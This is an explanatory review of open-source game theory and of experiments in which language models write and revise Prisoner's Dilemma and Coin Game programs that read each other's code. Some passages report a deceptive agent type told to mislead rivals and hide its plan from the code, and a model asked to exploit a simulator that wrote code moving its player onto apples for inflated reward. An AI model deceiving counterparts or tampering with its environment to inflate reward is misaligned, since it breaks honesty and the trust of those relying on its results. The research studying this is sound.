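# Language model agents writing and revising programs in open-source games

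## Games in which programs read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the rival program's source code as input and then picks a move for its author. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, but until recently nearly all of the work was theoretical. Large language models can both read and write code, and since 2025 researchers have used them as the authors. A model writes a program, sees how it fared, reads the rival's code and writes a new version. It is an open question whether the programs will become conditional cooperators, which cooperate only with rivals that cooperate in return; exploiters, which gain by defecting while the rival cooperates; or code that does well against the rivals it was written for and badly against everyone else. The theory can be used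 to identify which outcomes can last once players reach them, but is much less useful for predicting which ones they will reach.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual base game (the game whose moves earn the payoffs) is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first study to put language models into this setting, uses the traditional payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T = 5 (the temptation), two cooperators get R = 3 each (the reward), two defectors get P = 1 each (the punishment), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S = 0 (the "sucker's payoff"). In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

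| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, game theorists call it dominant. But if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

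When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. (For repeated play, theorists also require 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.) In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the programs play a repeated game, so cooperation can come from the history of moves as well as from the code. The theory below concerns a single play, where cooperation can come only from the code.

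### Programs as moves

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 considered players who can see each other's programs. The definition used today comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

Player 1 submits program p₁ and player 2 submits p₂. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move, or a probability of each move. The moves determine payoffs in the base game, so each pair of programs gives the players expected payoffs U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂). The pair is a program equilibrium if no program p₁′ gives U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and no p₂′ gives U₂(p₁, p₂′) > U₂(p₁, p₂). This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing alone, applied to a larger game whose moves are programs.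 The definition requires every program to finish and return a move. Tennenholtz guaranteed this by using a small language that has no loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a set of programs that all halt against one another.

Three programs illustrate the effect of letting programs read each other's code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot compares its rival's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. The names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), though McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz had each described a version of CliqueBot earlier.

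| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the bottom right cell, both players have submitted CliqueBot and get 3 each. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot gets 0. No other program can earn more than 1, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though it cannot be an equilibrium when the game is played directly.

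DefectBot against DefectBot is also an equilibrium. A player who switches to CliqueBot still gets 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot gets 0, so neither player gains by switching. The remaining pairs are not equilibria. For instance, if one player uses DefectBot and the other uses CliqueBot, the first would do better to switch to CliqueBot and get 3.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, a "folk theorem" like those for repeated games. A player's threat point is the payoff the player can still secure when the others do their worst, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The theorem says that some program equilibrium produces any payoffs that the players can reach through independent, possibly random, choices and that give each player at least their threat point. In the proof, every player submits the same program text, which prescribes each player's part and punishes anyone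 whose text differs. These equilibria need not be fair. Suppose the shared program has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Both averages are above 1, the most a deviator can get, so neither player gains by deviating.

The weakness of all these constructions is that they compare texts. If two people write CliqueBot independently, their programs will almost certainly differ somewhere. Each program then finds a mismatch and defects, and the payoffs drop from 3 each to 1 each, although both people had the same intention. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example that changing a comment is enough to cause a mismatch. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, gave other examples in a podcast interview with Filan (2026),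 *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: an extra space, or one author writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" where the other writes "if different, defect, else cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but Oesterheld thought this very difficult for people who write at different times and whose programs are longer than one line. An author could instead give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that the author would then have to know the future partners in advance.

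### Cooperation without identical code

The natural remedy is to look at what the rival program does rather than how its text is written. The simplest way to learn what it does is to run it. But if both programs try this, they never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. So long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can defect against a cooperating FairBot, so FairBot's author never gets the payoff of 0. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

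The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that a proof system can prove a sentence whenever it can prove that "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true". The relevant sentence here is "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of it would give each FairBot what it is searching for, so both would cooperate and the sentence would be true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code, programming language or even set of axioms.

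FairBot in its pure form has unlimited time to search for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a version that could run on a real computer, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only proofs of up to k characters. Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, and since no rival can exploit a DupocBot, no deviation earns more than 3 and the pair is a program equilibrium. If k is only ten, even a trivial fact about the rival takes more than ten characters to write down, so the program defects.

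These outcomes are hard to guess. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted defection. The mirror-image program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival will defect. By the same theorem, two CupodBots defect on each other, because the self-fulfilling prediction is now defection, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot. The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it in 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Critch and colleagues conclude that if designers cannot foresee the result of one game between two fully specified programs, it makes little sense to assume that the designers are in equilibrium.

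FairBot and DupocBot have another weakness: they cooperate with CooperateBot, earning 3 when they could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the rival cooperates with it and also, in a slightly stronger proof system, that the rival defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, so it is both a conditional cooperator and an exploiter of naive rivals.

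Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, although Critch and colleagues expect better search methods to shorten this a great deal. A DupocBot also defects against a rival whose code is too tangled for the search to analyse, even if that rival would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about a neural network's output may be entirely infeasible. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose using a language model as an approximate interpreter to read the code instead. This works on ordinary programs but gives up the guarantee of a proof.

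*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) makes simulation workable with one small change. The program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so it eventually stops, after about 1/ε steps on average. The innermost copy cooperates and each copy around it repeats that move, so both programs cooperate in the real game. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then copies the rival's last move, except that here the copied move comes from a simulation.

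Cooperating unconditionally with probability ε leaves the simulating program slightly exposed to defectors. Against DefectBot, a program with ε = 0.05 cooperates one time in twenty and averages 0.95 instead of 1. DefectBot averages 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Another rival might defect only occasionally. If it cooperates with probability q, the simulating program cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the rival's average payoff is 3qx + (1 − q)(1 + 4x). With the payoffs used here, this is highest at q = 1 whenever ε is below one third, so full cooperation is the best response and two such simulating programs form an equilibrium.

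Cooper and colleagues showed that the method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts on average 2 − 2ε new simulations for each one it runs. This is more than one when ε is small, so the process may never end. Giving all programs access to the same random numbers fixes this and recovers almost the whole range of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They also prove that without shared random numbers, no program that relies on simulation can recover the whole range.

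Researchers call all of these programs "robust" but have no exact definition of the word. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at the poster for his work with Cooper and Conitzer found this strange. Researchers agree that a harmless difference in the rival's code should not destroy cooperation, but they have not settled what counts as harmless or how harshly a program should punish a rival that defects 5% more often than it might.

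### Many equilibria, and no rule for choosing

Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria to the base game without removing any. Duclaux and colleagues state as a theorem that if the base game has an equilibrium in plain moves, programs that always play those moves form a program equilibrium. A program that ignores its input cannot respond to a change in the rival's code, so a player who deviates faces the same fixed move as in the base game. Mutual defection therefore always remains a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however many sophisticated cooperative programs are permitted.

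A proof that cooperative equilibria exist does not establish where players will end up if they revise their programs step by step. Mutual defection is not very stable, since a player can replace DefectBot with CliqueBot or DupocBot without lowering their payoff. But the replacement earns nothing extra until the other player makes a matching change, so until then players can't use differences in payoff to find their way to cooperation.

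FairBot similarly has more than one best response, meaning a program that earns the most against it, and this can do more harm. CooperateBot earns 3 against FairBot, the same as FairBot does, and is much simpler, so an author looking for a best response may submit it. The best response to CooperateBot is to defect, and the best response to a defector is also to defect. Three rewrites, each a best response to the rival's latest code, can therefore lead from full cooperation to full defection. CliqueBot and PrudentBot prevent the first rewrite because CooperateBot earns 0 against either of them. Their willingness to exploit programs that always cooperate thus makes cooperation harder to erode, although CliqueBot still has the brittleness described above.

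The path players take depends on where they start, which programs they consider and how they revise them. Researchers have also studied selection within a fixed library of such programs, as well as games in which a program sees only part of its rival's code, but the basic difficulty remains in both cases.

### Tournaments and learners before language models

Before language models could write the programs, there were two kinds of evidence: contests between human programmers, and small learning algorithms.

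In 2013 Alex Mennen held a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong, a forum where many users are interested in decision theory. Entrants submitted functions written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played one round against every other. It received its opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to choose a move. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs took part, and the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winning program was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

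Much of that ranking was luck. Three entries that simply cooperated with everybody scored 24, 28 and 26, although they behaved identically. A commenter reran the whole field 100 times, and the order changed:

| Program's author | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected on everyone else |
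| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Never cooperated in the original run, despite more complicated code |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Moved at random, mostly defecting |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Moved at random |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Moved at random |

The two leaders in the reruns defected almost every time. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a rival that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point. The other was a mimic, meant to copy rivals that simulated it properly and to defect on the rest. Its author had expected many more mimics and a good deal of mutual cooperation, but many of the programs entered cooperated with a defector for poor reasons. One of them did so because the rival's code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own text.

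These results tell us more about this particular pool of programs than about open-source games in general. Defecting scores well when many entries are easy to exploit, and a program designed to recognise thoughtful partners finds few of them. The programs were also not in equilibrium, because entrants wrote them without seeing the others' code and had no chance to revise. Several commenters asked for later rounds in which people could study the code and improve on it. One predicted that the random programs would then lose badly, because a rival can easily detect them and defect.

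A later contest on the prediction market site Manifold, which Filan entered, used short JavaScript programs and had a time limit and a betting market on the winner. Many entrants again relied on surface features, for example by cooperating with any program containing a string that, on its own, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan realised afterwards that the smart strategy was to submit several programs that cooperated with one favourite and defected on everyone else, and to bet on the favourite.

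*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) is the closest earlier study of programs that change over time. Its players are reinforcement learners, algorithms that adjust their behaviour to raise their reward, and each can predict how the other will act towards it. Four probabilities describe a learner: how often it predicts the rival's move before acting, and how often it cooperates without predicting, after predicting cooperation, and after predicting defection. A learner must skip the prediction at least one time in a thousand, which ends the regress of mutual prediction just as ε does in Oesterheld's program, and its probabilities can be set to match that program very closely. After each play of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, both learners shift their probabilities slightly in the direction expected to increase their reward.

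In Hutter's experiment, "naive" learners, which treat the rival as fixed, ended in mutual defection. Learners that anticipate the rival's next adjustment and try to influence it reliably reached mutual cooperation. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, the two players finished with average payoffs of about 29.2 and 28.7, compared with 30 for perfect cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe earlier work on transparent reinforcement learners as showing that such agents do not converge on cooperation, but in this experiment that was true only of the naive learners.

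Hutter also started naive learners almost at the cooperative solution, with about 95% cooperation towards predicted cooperators and 5% towards predicted defectors. They cooperated at first, but cooperation decayed after a few hundred steps. Against a rival that is nearly but not perfectly a FairBot, cooperating unconditionally scores slightly higher than conditioning on a prediction, because it avoids occasional rounds of retaliation. The naive learner therefore stops conditioning on its prediction, and its rival no longer has a reason to cooperate. The experiment thus reproduced the slide from FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot. Learners that anticipated each other's adjustments kept conditioning on their predictions and stayed cooperative for the full 1,000 steps.

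Their success did not carry over to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each receives −30, the worst outcome, if neither swerves. Chicken has two equilibria in plain moves, and each player prefers a different one. A learner that assumed larger adjustments by its rival could push a more cautious learner into swerving. In one such pairing, their average payoffs were 33 and 9.8, respectively. When both learners assumed the larger adjustments, they averaged about 21, well short of the 30 from mutual swerving. Some simplified versions of the algorithms led both players to drive straight, each predicting that the other would swerve.

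## How the experiments are run: write, read, play, rewrite

A language model can replace its whole program between matches, whereas Hutter's learners adjusted four probabilities a little at a time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner run their experiment in cycles called meta-rounds. In each one, two language model agents each write a program, and the programs play the base game against each other. Both agents then see the code and the results before they write again.

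### One meta-round, step by step

The agents write in two stages. First, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ask the model to act as a game theorist, analyse the source code its rival last submitted, and describe a strategy in prose precisely enough for a programmer to implement. The prompt also contains the rules and payoffs, the model's objective, the current meta-round number, and a full record of earlier meta-rounds. In the first meta-round there is no earlier code, so the model writes without any information about its rival.

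In the second stage, the model turns the prose plan into a Python function. The prompt contains the plan and the technical requirements, but not the objective or the rival's old code, so the model can use what it noticed about the rival only if the plan includes it. The rival sees the finished code but never the plan. The model may not add comments or import software, although it can use a few supplied tools for random numbers, arithmetic and searching text.

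For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the function has four inputs:

| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| `my_history` | The program's own moves so far in this match |
| `opp_history` | The rival's moves so far in this match |
| `my_program_code` | The program's own source code |
| `opponent_program_code` | The complete source code that the rival is using now |

Each function returns "C" or "D" in every round. A match lasts 10 rounds, so two programs that always cooperate with each other earn 30 points each, and two that always defect earn 10 each. The agents then begin the next meta-round. A run consists of 10 meta-rounds, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner carried out 10 independent runs, or "seeds", for each pairing of agents. All the agents used Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. There were three types of agent and six possible pairings, so the runs produced 1,200 programs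 for each base game.

No language model takes part while the programs are playing, so a function must use ordinary Python to examine its rival's source code, for example by searching for a particular word or parsing the code into a tree of statements. These methods are closer to the surface checks that people used in the LessWrong and Manifold tournaments than to DupocBot's search for a proof. Kimi-K2 might understand one rival's program but still be unable to write a short function that correctly analyzes the next one.

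Some of the wording could also affect how much the agents cooperate. The prompt asks for a "winning strategy", which suggests a contest, although both players can do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also gives the length of the match and, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total number of meta-rounds, so the agents know when their rival will no longer be able to retaliate. Because these features are the same for every type of agent, they shouldn't bias comparisons between types much, but they make it harder to generalise from the overall level of cooperation.

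### The three types of agent

The types differ only in their stated objective. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tell all three to maximise their final score, and then add the following:

- Payoff-maximising (PM) agents should be efficient and strategic, concentrating on improving their own score and defending it against attempts to reduce it.
- Cooperative payoff-maximising (CPM) agents should pursue their score in the most cooperative way available. They do not want to manipulate, deceive or harm the rival, but they will defend themselves against exploitation if necessary.
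- Deceptive payoff-maximising (DPM) agents may consider misleading the rival wherever this benefits them. Their instructions point out that the rival will see their code in later rounds, so the code's logic or presentation can itself mislead. If they want to hide something, they should explain the deception in the prose plan and tell the programmer not to reveal it in the code.

An agent given the CPM objective can write programs other than CooperateBot. A program that cooperates until the rival defects fits the CPM objective well, and it also fits the PM objective if the rival retaliates against defection. The DPM objective permits deception without requiring it, so a DPM agent that expects honesty to earn a higher payoff can submit an entirely honest program. The labels therefore describe what the agents were told, and one has to inspect the code to find out what they wrote.

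"Final score" is also ambiguous. It could mean the score in the current match or the total over all ten meta-rounds. Only an agent that cares about the total has a reason to build a cooperative relationship.

### The Coin Game

Tit for tat and its variants appear throughout the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a language model could reproduce a good strategy from its training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore added a second base game with fewer ready-made answers.

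In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move simultaneously around a small grid, and a player who leaves on one side reappears on the other. The grid always holds one red coin and one blue coin. When a player collects a coin, a new one of the same colour appears at a random location. Under the rules in the agents' prompt, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, and the rival loses 2 points if the coin is the rival's colour. The paper's main text mentions the point for collecting one's own colour and the rival's loss of 2, but leaves out the point for taking the rival's coin, which is what tempts players to take it.

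When a player takes a coin of the rival's colour, the player gains 1 point and the rival loses 2, so their combined score falls by 1. Suppose both players take whatever coin is nearest and each collects 20 coins, half of them in each colour. Each gains 20 points from collecting and loses 20 because the rival took ten coins of their colour, so both end with zero. If they had each collected only their own colour, and had managed just 12 coins because they had to walk further, they would have had 12 points each. Cooperation means leaving the rival's coins alone, even though picking up a nearby one earns the player an extra point whatever the rival does.

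In the Coin Game, the function also receives the current state of the grid, and it returns a direction of movement instead of "C" or "D". Its author has to handle both navigation and strategy. A low score may come from poor route-finding as well as from conflict, so payoffs measure cooperation less directly than they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Run-time reading and between-round reading

Agents can use a rival's code in two ways. In between-round reading, the language model reads the program the rival submitted last round before writing its own next one. In run-time reading, which program equilibrium depends on, the finished program inspects the rival's current code.

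Suppose two models play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. They can read each other's old code, but their new programs cannot read each other. Nothing in a model's new program can affect the rival's move, so defecting is dominant, just as it is when the game is played directly. The model's best choice is a program that defects, however well it has understood the old code. Even if the rival's old program were CliqueBot, it could not carry out its threat, because it would have no current source code to compare with its own.

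Duclaux and colleagues state this more generally. They represent the information available to a program about its rival as a function that maps the rival's program to a belief about it. Under full transparency, the belief identifies the rival's exact program. If the function returns the same belief for every program the rival could submit, it provides no information, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game.

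When programs read each other's code at run time, an author's incentives change because the rival's move can depend on the code it faces. For example, if two DupocBots are matched and one author switches to DefectBot, the other DupocBot stops cooperating. In a single play, only a program that reacts to the rival's current code in this way can make defection unprofitable.

Over several meta-rounds, reading the rival's program between rounds can support cooperation in another way. A model that finds its rival defected last time can submit DefectBot next time, so the models are playing a repeated game in which each program is one move. The threat then comes from the model that writes the program rather than from the program itself, and it deters only agents that care about later meta-rounds. Source code is also mostly unnecessary for this, since a record of the rival's past moves would often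 be enough.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's matches add another route, because each one lasts 10 rounds and a program can respond to the rival's moves during the match. Tit for tat does this without reading any code. However, the agents know how long the match is, and reading the rival's program before a rewrite can help them exploit this. Against a rival known to play tit for tat, the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of 30. If both agents adopt that program, the best response is then to defect from the ninth round, which earns 30 instead of 28. Each further rewrite moves the first defection one round earlier, so nine rewrites starting from tit for tat would leave cooperation only in the opening round.

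This prediction assumes perfect best responses, which language models may not write. Still, it shows what run-time reading could add even in a repeated game. A program could check the rival's current code for a planned defection and, if it found one, refuse to cooperate from the start, which would make the plan unprofitable.

To detect run-time reading, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculate an Opponent Script Access Score. Their software marks the input that contains the rival's source code and traces whether it flows into the program's variables, function calls and conditions. A high score means that the program uses the rival's code while playing; a low score means that it relies on the history of moves or on its own fixed logic. The score does not measure how well a program analyses the code, so even a crude search for the word "defect" would register. They did not run a comparison in which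 the programs could not see the rival's current code, so it is difficult to tell how much of any cooperation in their experiment depends on run-time reading. Reciprocity based on the history of moves could produce the same payoffs.

Models also don't necessarily read a rival's old code when they have access to it. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had language models edit programs over many rounds of competition, normally with the rival's code hidden. One variation used Core War, a game in which two programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer's memory, and gave each model a copy of its rival's code from the previous round. Each pair of models played 10 tournaments of 15 rounds.

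| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from the hidden-code setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 improved the most and read the least, so its improvement is unlikely to have come mainly from reading. Three models are too few to tell much about whether reading helps in general, but the pattern shows that an experimenter who wants to study reading between rounds has to check that it took place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner include the old code in the prompt, so the model doesn't choose whether to open it.

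### One program for all the players

Some experiments resemble open-source games but have no rival. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had a language model write a single Python function that controlled all ten players in a game. The model saw how the group fared and revised the function three times. The function received the game state and the number of the player it was controlling, so players running the same code could behave differently. It received no rival's code, and the prompt made clear that every player would run the same program.

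One of the two games, Cleanup, is a dilemma about contributing to a public good. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing when a nearby river becomes too polluted. A player who cleans the river loses 1 point, and everyone benefits. In the other game, Gathering, players collect apples from a common supply and can temporarily knock each other out of play.

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model saw the previous code and the average reward per player. In the other, it also saw measures of the group's efficiency, equality, peacefulness and success in preserving apples for later. The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, where the whole group's average score per time step rose from 1.79 points to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In Gathering the averages barely changed. Each average comes from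 three independent runs, and Gemini's ranges in Cleanup overlap considerably (1.16 to 2.57 without the extra measures and 1.44 to 3.49 with them), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Gallego's explanation is that average reward in Cleanup can be low either because too few players are cleaning or because too many are, and the other measures help the model distinguish the two cases. The programs fit this explanation. The model wrote rules that assigned more cleaners as pollution increased when it had the fuller feedback, but it wrote fixed assignments when it had only the reward. One of these allowed only four of the ten players ever to clean.

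Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, added a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the first model's instructions, feedback and supporting code. Its goal was to maximise the group's total reward in some runs and the reward of the worst-off player in others. In Cleanup, the second model introduced an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs with the worst-off-player goal and in none of the four with the total-reward goal. Three of the mechanisms rotated cleaning duty over time, and in the fourth all the players switched between cleaning and collecting at the same time.

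Gemini's programs earned the group almost as much reward when the goal was to help the worst-off player (3.16 points per time step) as when it was to maximise the total (3.20). The worst-off player's reward over the whole game was 290 with the first goal and −211 with the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs, the difference in group reward was larger, with 2.57 points per time step when the goal was to help the worst-off player and 3.12 when it was to maximise the total.

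In these studies, one author writes the code that all the players run, so cooperation is not a response to a rival who could defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an author who must choose one program for both players has no reason to choose DefectBot, which earns 1 each against itself, over CooperateBot, which earns 3 each against itself. In an open-source game, the author chooses only one of the two programs, and DefectBot earns 5 against CooperateBot. Similarly, in Cleanup, an author who controlled a single player might delete its cleaning shifts and let the other nine do the work, but an author of shared code who deletes those shifts stops all ten players from cleaning.

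Gallego calls the cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". The programs show that language models can write sophisticated schedules for dividing up work, but Gallego leaves to future work the question of whether those schedules would last if each player could rewrite its own code.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes one test of cheating, in which a player runs different code from the others. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of exploiting the game's software. One program it wrote altered the stored positions to move its player directly onto apples. That player's reward rose from 104 to 1,000 while the other nine ran an optimised cooperative program. Attacking the simulator is different from ordinary free-riding, but the shared program had no defence against it.

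### How the designs compare

Several other studies use parts of the same cycle. Lin and colleagues have two agents take turns writing a best response to each other's code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model write new programs against a growing pool of earlier ones. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) also turns prose strategies into Python, but then holds the programs fixed and lets higher-scoring types spread. In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents write programs that cooperate with similar code, but the agents did not rewrite them afterward.

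In the table, "mixed" means that the players can gain by cooperating but are also tempted to defect.

| Study | What the model reads before writing | What the program reads while playing | Players' interests | Do rivals adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, main experiment | Rival's previous code and the full history | Rival's current code, its own code and the game so far | Mixed | Yes, both rewrite in every meta-round |
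| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, similarity experiment | No earlier rival code | Rival's current code and past moves | Mixed | No |
| Duclaux and colleagues | No model writes the strategies; they come from a fixed library | All or part of the information about the rival's current code | Mixed | Only through selection |
| Yang and colleagues, Core War variation | Rival's previous code, if the model opens it | The state of the game, with no copy of the rival's source supplied | Opposed | Yes, both rewrite in every round |
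| Hennes and colleagues | Code or summaries of the current mixture of opponents | Observations of the game | Opposed | The pool grows, but old programs stay fixed |
| Lin and colleagues | Rival's current code | The state of the game | Shared | Yes, in turn |
| Willis and colleagues | No rival code | Past moves | Mixed | Only through selection |
| Gallego, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* | Previous version of the shared program and its results | The state of the game and the player's number | One author controls every player | There is no separate rival |

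Only Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's two experiments have language models write programs that read each other's code at run time, in games where the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Of the two, only the main experiment also has the models rewrite their programs. The other experiments can still show how well models analyse code or write a best response. But Lin and colleagues' games are fully cooperative, so players have no temptation to defect, and in the purely competitive games the players cannot both gain.

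The timing of the rewrites also affects what a model can learn. Lin and colleagues hold one program fixed while the other agent responds, so the new program will face the same code that the model read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents write at the same time, so each may be reading a program that its rival is about to replace. Even if a model analyses the old code correctly, its best response to that code can fail against the new program. A program that reads its opponent's code at run time can check whether the code has changed since the model saw it, but only if the model has written a check that can recognise the change.

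## Predicting what a rival's program will do

To cooperate conditionally, a player must be able to tell cooperators from defectors in time to respond. The language model can do this between rounds, or the finished program can do it at run time. Most of the evidence concerns the language model, which is far better at reading a rival's code than the programs it writes are.

### The SPARC benchmark

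Before letting models play, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether the models could understand this kind of code. Their benchmark, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library for research on the game. The strategies range from 23 to 278 lines of code, with an average of 76; 154 are deterministic and 85 involve chance.

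The model sees the source code of one strategy and answers yes or no to whether that program will cooperate in all 10 rounds if its opponent does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running each strategy against a program that always cooperates and checking whether the strategy ever defected.

Names and comments can reveal what a program does, since a model that has read about tit for tat hardly needs to analyse a class named after it. The benchmark therefore has three versions. The original version leaves the code unchanged. The masked version removes comments and documentation and gives classes meaningless names. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings, leaving little besides the program's structure. Most models answered under two prompts, one demanding an immediate answer and one asking for step-by-step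 reasoning first. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering anyway, received only the first prompt.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the twelve models. The first three columns of scores are for immediate answers and the last three for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original, immediate | Masked, immediate | Obfuscated, immediate | Original, step by step | Masked, step by step | Obfuscated, step by step |
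|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

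Kimi-K2's scores matter most because it wrote all the programs in the main experiment. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were correct about 83% to 87% of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, which is fair for the best models but less so for weaker ones. Between the original and obfuscated versions, o4-mini lost 3.4 points, or about eight programs. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 82.2% to 68.9% even with step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 Coder fell from 68.5% to 49.8% when answering immediately. These weaker models seem to have relied partly on the names in the code, which a rival can choose freely.

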